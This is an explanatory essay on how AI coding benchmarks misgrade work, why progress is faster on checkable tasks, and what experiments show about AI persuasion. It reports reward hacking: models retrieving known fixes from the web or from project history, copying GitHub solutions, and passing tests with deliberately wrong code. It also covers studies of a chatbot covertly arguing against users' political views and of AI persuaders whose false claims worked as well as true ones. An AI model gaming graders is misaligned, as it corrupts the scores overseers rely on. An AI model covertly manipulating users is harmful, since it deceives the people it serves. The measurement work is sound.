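The environment can also cause wrong grades. One SWE-bench Pro container lacks software that a test needs, so the test can't run and the grader records a failure whatever the agent has done.

### How many tasks are faulty?

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, so an agent that solved every task except these would score 83.6%.

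OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1% of the public tasks) to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

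AI agents can check far more suites than people can. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% in coding, 38.4% in professional work and 41.5% in medicine. Suites that cover more of the labour market may therefore have less reliable graders than the coding suites they are meant to improve on.

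The auditor makes mistakes too. In a check on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reported 24 faults. Fourteen of these matched the 21 that the suite's maintainers had independently decided to fix, so it missed a third of the known faults. The other ten may be false alarms or real faults that the maintainers overlooked. In this check, the auditor could also read records of agents' runs, which it did not have in the large audit. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, models' average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which suggests that the faults in those two suites mostly cause good work to fail.

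### Code that works but isn't finished

Even a grader that recognised correct code perfectly could still pass code that a project can't use. In August 2025, METR compared automatic grading with holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the result could be used as it stands. METR used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, whose developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average.

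Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple scaffold, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks. Four of these runs had passed the tests, but none of the 15 produced work that could be merged into the project's code without substantial further work.

| Fault | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
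| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Faults outside the core functionality were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji. Its code passed all 26 tests, but it duplicated the work of an existing function in the library and added unnecessary checks.

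METR estimated that this code would take 15 minutes to fix. Its average estimate was 26 minutes for the four passing runs, about a third of the time the developers had needed for the whole job, and 42 minutes for all 15 runs. These figures suggest that even unfinished work could save time. But the estimates are rough, and METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. The tasks came from METR's trial of developer productivity, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

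Four passing runs is a very small sample. If half of all passing code were ready to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. Both projects are also large and mature, with strict rules on documentation and testing that many software teams don't have.

### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these had passed the automatic grader. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change, and it asked them to ignore missing tests, the one fault shared by all four passing runs in the earlier study.

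Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so some rejections have little to do with the quality of the code. To allow for this, METR had maintainers review 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 50%.

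After this correction, the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and the gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Some rejections were for style, but other rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The correction is uncertain. If the maintainers recognised some of the human changes as already merged, 68% is too high and the correction should be larger.

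METR counted every change that failed the tests as unusable. It checked 31 of these changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the grader had rejected a good change. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because METR looked for good changes that the tests had rejected, while OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model often failed and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution.

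The models improved over the period, but their acceptance rate did not always rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected changes now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

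It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and on scikit-learn the gap shrank. One commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better*, a LessWrong discussion of the data, objects that the study includes nothing newer than Sonnet 4.5 and so misses the jump in quality that many users noticed with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

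The choice of grader greatly affects time horizons. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these tasks at about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about eight minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both figures are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so these results don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. METR concludes that people who read a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve will overestimate how useful the agent is.

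Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Standards for merging also vary by project. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion merges every AI-written change to a one-person project and deals with problems as they come up.

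### What a 50% rejection rate does to a score

Suppose an agent passes 80% of a suite's 500 tasks, and the people who need the work would reject half of what passes. The agent has 400 passes, of which 200 are usable, so the usable share is 40%. Including false negatives, the usable share is

*U* = *S*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *S*)*w*

where *S* is the score, *r* the share of passing work that people would reject, and *w* the share of failing work that they would accept. If *w* is 4%, close to METR's one task in 27, the usable share rises only from 40% to 41%. Even if half of the failed work were good, it would reach only 50%.

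False negatives, where the grader fails good work, matter much more at low scores. Suppose an agent scores 20%. Rejecting half of its passing work would lower the score by ten points, but if one in eight of its failures is actually good, counting those would add the ten points back, and the original score would be right by accident. As scores rise, fewer failures remain that may be good and more passes may be bad, so the same rejection rate takes off more points.

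If every agent had half of its passing work rejected, their ranking would stay the same, but in practice the rejection rate varies. An agent that scores 70% and has 30% of its passing work rejected produces more usable work (49%) than one that scores 80% and has half rejected (40%). In METR's study, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

Suites can also miss progress. If the rejection rate for passing work falls from 50% to 25% while the score stays at 80%, the share of tasks with usable work rises from 40% to 60%, but the suite shows no improvement. Some of Sonnet 4.5's gains in code quality were of this kind.

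### Answers the agent did not work out

An agent may also pass by reproducing an answer from its training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks for up to 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash recalled the username fix in this test. The other two models also revealed details they could hardly have guessed, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

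This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. The faulty tasks give a better indication. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. R&D World lists a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, well above 83.6%, so Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the 82 faulty tasks. A strong model could guess some of the missing requirements, and the score doesn't distinguish those it guessed from those it remembered.

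Reward hacking, by contrast, happens during the test, and can be as simple as looking up the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's history, which the container included by mistake. When Cursor blocked both routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

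The drop of 14 points is much smaller than the 63% might suggest. Opus 4.8 had looked up the answers to about 55% of all tasks, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those without looking them up. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another model. It copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of those tasks when its access was blocked.

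Lookups can distort trends more than they distort any one score, because newer models do more of them. On a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages, Opus 4.8 beat the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 points without it, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Jain did not find the same increase in lookups in OpenAI's models.

The amount of reward hacking also varies between suites. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes 712 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, of which 500 passed. An AI judge classed 24 of the passes as reward hacking, and counting them as failures would lower the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend of training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin,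 traces the jump to the project history left in the containers and reports that closing this route revealed several other routes.

### Are the faults cheap to repair?

One reply to these findings is that they reflect careless test design, which the designers can fix. Dan and colleagues offer the best evidence for this. They reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The engineers they hired spent 404 hours on it, not counting the research team's time. Of the repairs, 228 corrected the grading setup or environment, and 119 added a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions didn't mention. A repaired instruction went into the new version only after a second engineer had solved the task from the text alone.

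The best agent, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, even though Dan and colleagues had cut off internet access and graded every solution in a fresh container. Flaws in the suite therefore caused many of the strongest agents' remaining failures on the old version, and the old scores understated how well those agents could write code that meets a clear specification.

The repair still left many false positives. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the 642 tasks and found 23 that a deliberately wrong solution could pass. One of these solutions was supposed to rewrite database queries but just contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The auditors then fixed all 23 tasks. Their audit shows that one round of repair isn't enough, though it doesn't show that 23% of real passes are wrong, since agents may rarely submit such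 solutions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Adding missing requirements also removes some of the hidden context found in ordinary work. The repaired tests still measure whether the code works, not whether a maintainer would accept it.

### Would telling the agent the standards be enough?

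METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems its maintainers found. Its 2025 study gives limited support for this, because 11 of the 15 runs had formatting, style-check or type errors even though METR had told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run any style checks the project used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early-2025 model in a basic scaffold, and newer models follow such instructions better.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks. The agent receives each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Its work scores zero if it breaks any condition the maintainer considers essential for merging, and otherwise earns points for quality. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest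 50 tasks.

These scores are well below the 73.0% that the same model achieved on SWE-bench Pro with lookups blocked, but the tasks are different and Cognition chose its tasks to be hard. Lu and colleagues don't report results without the guidelines, so it's unclear how much the guidelines helped. Even with them, the best model of the time was not reliable.

One of their examples suggests why. A maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer considered this a reason not to merge the change, although the guidelines didn't mention it. An auditor of SWE-bench Pro might say the task never stated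 this requirement and count the rejection as a false negative, while the maintainer would expect any competent colleague to see the problem.

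## Why is progress faster where success can be checked?

AI has improved fastest at work that a program can check, chiefly code and mathematics. A program can confirm in seconds that Opus 4.8's multi-line warnings print correctly, but a maintainer had to spot that the code would cause trouble later. The faster progress on checkable work has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts for work like the maintainer's review.

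### Four explanations

The best-known explanation is that laboratories can use automatic graders to reward models during training, which makes outputs that pass the grader more likely. If this is the main cause, progress in a field should speed up once someone builds a reliable grader for it and laboratories train on the results. Fields without a grader should improve only as far as skills carry over from other fields.

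Checks also help an agent while it works. An agent repairing Django can run the project's existing tests, read the error messages and try again before it submits. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success on each try. Five independent tries give it an 83% chance if it can recognise a correct result, but only 30% if it has to pick one blindly. Real tries are far from independent. Eight attempts only doubled o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench, whereas independent attempts would have more than quadrupled it. If this explanation is right, the same model should do worse without its tests, and agents should do well in any field where workers get quick feedback, with or without special training.

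Progress may also be faster in these fields because they have more useful training data. Open-source projects keep every version of their code along with the tests it had to pass, and mathematics textbooks print answers. A laboratory can also have a model write thousands of solutions, keep the ones that pass and train on those. Few negotiations leave a transcript, and even a transcript can't show whether a different opening offer would have worked. If data is the main limit on progress, models should be better at code than at negotiation even before any reinforcement learning, and a lagging field should catch up when companies start recording how people work in it.

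Finally, the gap may come partly from what people measure. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can grade, so gains on those tasks are easier to see. METR raised this possibility about its own comparison of fields. If this were the whole explanation, agents would improve just as fast on good tests of harder-to-check work.

All four explanations could be true at once, and existing results do little to distinguish them. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched transcripts from METR's suite for properties that make agents stronger at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. Its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the method and the data. A program scored every task in that suite, so the search could hardly have shown how agents perform on tasks that programs can't score.

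### One step of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Laboratories use many variants, but a typical step for a bug repair similar to the username task looks like this.

The model receives the bug report and a container with the faulty code, and attempts the repair eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The grader runs the tests and gives an attempt 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for the two passes and −0.25 for the six failures. It then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction

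Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(aᵢ)

where *aᵢ* is attempt *i*, *rᵢ* its reward, *r̄* the average reward and π(*aᵢ*) the probability that the model assigns to that attempt. The term ∇ log π(*aᵢ*) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The two successful attempts therefore become more likely and the six failures less likely. A real step combines many tasks, after which the updated model starts on a new batch.

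In the formula, the grader's verdict is the only measure of a repair's quality. Training therefore does nothing to discourage duplicated code that the tests overlook, and it rewards the model for exploiting any loophole in them, which is known as reward hacking.

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful for training when the model solves it some of the time. Suite designers look for similar tasks, because one that every agent passes or every agent fails can't separate good agents from bad ones. If a model had a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, which is the ceiling for Terminal-Bench 3.0, it would pass at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time.

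Automatic grading matters so much because training requires so many attempts. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1 to produce steady gains over many thousands of steps. A run might have 5,000 steps, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task. If people graded each attempt in 3.5 minutes, the average time METR's maintainers took to assess an agent's work, they would spend about 30 hours on each step and 75 working years on the whole run. Laboratories can train a second model to imitate human judgement much more quickly, but that model's mistakes then affect the reward.

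A training task and a task in a suite both consist of instructions, a working environment and a grader. The only difference is whether the score is reported or used to train the model. Laboratories build such training environments in large numbers. Anthropic has thousands, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report.

A developer can therefore raise a suite score without seeing the suite's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of late 2025. A developer could collect prompts about machine learning and cybersecurity, train a model on them, and noticeably lengthen its time horizon with one or two extra successes. The training would teach the model real skills, but the longer horizon would overstate the model's improvement at everything else.

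### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues tested models on both kinds of work. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its earlier suite, and some that are more open-ended.

The exponential trend continued on the checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is within the range of recent doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1.

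Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold per year. *METR Time Horizons* had already found this pace when version 1.1 came out, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. After that, a laboratory can't multiply its reinforcement learning without multiplying its whole budget. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

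A "working week" here means a week of an unusual kind of work. Tasks this long take a lot of work to build and time. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that collecting an incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. They also expect long tasks to be less valid, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained.

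MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, shows one kind of long task that agents can do. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) estimates that some of the programs agents recreated would take a human weeks. The copy can be checked against the original program, but few jobs that take weeks come with a finished version of the result.

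The judgement tests had no such reference. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the best designs came close to being useful but METR had no use for any of them.

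In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had evaluated Opus 5.5 before release with a dataset of this type called LMCA, which METR (2026) describes as a test of conceptual reasoning. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, according to *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026).

These results are less precise than a time horizon. The people who judged the evaluation designs would also have used them, so a sound design could fail because it didn't suit METR's plans, which the models may not have known. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is also hard to convert into a growth rate, because it might reflect a small improvement or a very large one. People disagree about the right scores for philosophical arguments, so a model that rated them better than the human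 raters did could look worse. Both tests come from AI research and neighbouring philosophy, and neither covers management or nursing. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The tests show that models are better at checkable work than at open-ended work. Models that can complete a week of checkable work did not design an evaluation that METR wanted. In an earlier test, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. These results count against the idea that the gap exists only because nobody had measured open-ended work. They don't show whether judgement is improving more slowly or just started from further behind.

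### Higher scores without better prediction

Large language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, then trained with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to the pace of development based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that basing a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises one of these drawbacks, that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores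 on capability indices but barely changed loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

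SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes the flat loss to OpenAI building o1 and o3 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. Comparing these models is then close to an experiment that changes only the training after pretraining, and it gives strong evidence that reinforcement learning can raise scores by a large amount on its own. But most of the benchmarks in a capability index have answers that a program can check, so the index would rise in the same way whether reinforcement learning had improved these models at everything or only at tasks with clear answers.

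The dates of past accelerations also suggest that reinforcement learning was a cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that growth in the Epoch index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, though many people attribute Anthropic's to coding agents that help with AI development.

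Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect on time horizons than some people expected. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) looks back on arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had accelerated but without a very large jump.

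In 2026, loss and capability diverged in the opposite direction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from Kinniment and two colleagues at METR. Besides differing in how well they predict text, models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. The indices capture this skill because they let models write as much as they need, but loss doesn't. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come more from longer reasoning and its recent ones more from better prediction. If that is right, progress now depends less on graders than it did in 2024 and 2025, and hard-to-check work should benefit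 more from that progress.

### Mathematics, where checking is nearly perfect

A proof checker such as Lean comes closer to a perfect grader than any set of unit tests. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already verified, so a persuasive argument with a gap fails. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to follow the proof to know that it is correct.

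AI agents have done very well under these conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had turned a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a computer-checked one in 24 days. They found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

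The Navier–Stokes search took up to 880,000 hours of agents' work, or a century of continuous effort. Nobody could have read everything the agents wrote. With a checker, a wrong argument wastes only computing time, so it makes sense to try a vast number of arguments. We can't tell from mathematics which of the four explanations matters most, however, because all four apply there. The checker can supply rewards in training and corrections during the work, every proof it accepts becomes reliable data, and solving a famous open problem attracts attention.

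Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, replied in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving problems is a proxy for it. They also argue that companies harm the subject when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. If nobody learns from a proof, it may not be a success for mathematics even though it passes the check.

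Checking a proof can't establish where its idea came from either. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method behind its solution after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The method's origin matters here because choosing a promising approach is the part of research that depends most on judgement.

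### A lag or a lasting gap?

Todd thinks AI's performance on hard-to-check work lags by only a couple of years. In Todd's view, people who expect AI to stall on such work confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd finds rapid progress almost everywhere, including on tasks that people call unverifiable, but concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. Skills also generalise from tasks that are easier to check.

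Several results fit this view. Agents improved as much on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, and models closed the gap in computer use within about a year and have done well in trials of persuasion. The progress from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" also fits. The evidence that skills transfer is more mixed, because Xiaomi had trained its models in every area where they improved, and the software-repair models failed at CyberGym.

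Naam argues that the 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal work is growing. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The gap may also last because some work has slow feedback that faster grading can't speed up. For example, it can take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

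The two sides disagree more about the trend than about the present. If horizons double every 3.6 months both on suites and in real work, the 33-fold gap stays constant and real work lags by about 18 months, close to Todd's couple of years. If horizons in real work double only half as fast, the gap passes 100-fold within a year and the lag keeps growing. Naam's figures for June to October 2026 fit the second case better, but they cover only four months at one company.

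Todd also predicts that four more years of existing trends would probably produce superhuman AI at many tasks that are difficult to verify. It could happen much sooner if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn, and Todd thinks that discovery is probably a verifiable task itself, which might take as little as a year. That depends on how much of AI research a program can check. A training run produces a number that anyone can compare with the last one. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied largely on a task of this type, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". But researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and which results to believe at larger scale, and Mythos 5 made those kinds of choices badly in June.

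## What do suites miss about persuasion, politics and timing?

Mistakes that involve other people are often harder to undo than a poor choice of experiment, because a researcher can usually run another experiment. In the billing job, for example, the employee has to win the database administrator's support and avoid the week when finance closes the accounts.

### Why a container can't hold a colleague

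No automatic grader can determine which email will convince the administrator. One administrator might want timings from the test database, while another might agree once the employee offers to watch the nightly import. The only sure way to learn whether a message works is to send it, and because reactions vary so much, researchers need many people to get a reliable average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used 19,145 participants to compare seven models.

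Interests also conflict. Finance would benefit from a faster report, but the administrator would take the blame if the change slowed down the import of payments. Anyone who sets a single pass mark for this job has to decide whose interests count. The right action depends on the date too. Adding an index may be good work on the 10th but disrupt the closing of the accounts on the 30th, and a grader that looks only at the finished code would give both the same score.

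An attempt to persuade someone can't be replayed either. An agent can repeat a suite's task from the same starting state, but an administrator who has turned down a request remembers it. Researchers therefore randomly assign many people to different treatments and compare the averages. This shows how persuasive an agent is in general, but not whether it would have persuaded a particular administrator.

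### AI against debate champions and canvassers

These obstacles explain why suites leave persuasion out, but they aren't evidence that AI is bad at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill directly in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

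The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
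| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI tied with these coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, instead of 294 words sent almost at once. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness across all the groups (R² of 0.89). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

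In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for over seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. Still, the initial effects show that the lack of persuasion tasks in the suites was not a sign that AI is weak at persuasion.

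### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these conversations, the researchers supplied the topic and a person paid to discuss it. An AI system in ordinary use has to find its own opportunities to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks.

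For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

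Lack of opportunity explains part of this tenfold gap. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

But the effect was small even among people who heard the arguments. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, twice the effect on the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were brief. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

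The same models were highly persuasive in a separate survey experiment on basic income, so the weak result doesn't mean they lacked the skill. A test that starts with a willing listener measures how well an agent persuades once it has someone's attention, but not how often it gets that chance or how far it can push without annoying people. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it, even though the researchers had told the chatbot to raise the subject at most once per relevant session. A less cautious chatbot might have changed more minds but also lost more users.

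### Persuading strangers and persuading colleagues

Neither study measures whether an agent could persuade the database administrator. A participant risks nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 55, but an administrator who agrees to a change may have to repair the damage at three in the morning. More facts won't necessarily help, because the administrator may accept every claim about the report's speed and still not want the risk. The employee may have to offer something in return, such as making the change at a weekend or being on call afterwards. The experiments involved no such bargaining, and no rival argued the other side.

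People who work together also know each other already and will deal with each other again. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to their audience, and that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Their participants could barely tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. But an administrator who approves a change because of a false claim will find out when the import fails, and will be harder to convince next time.

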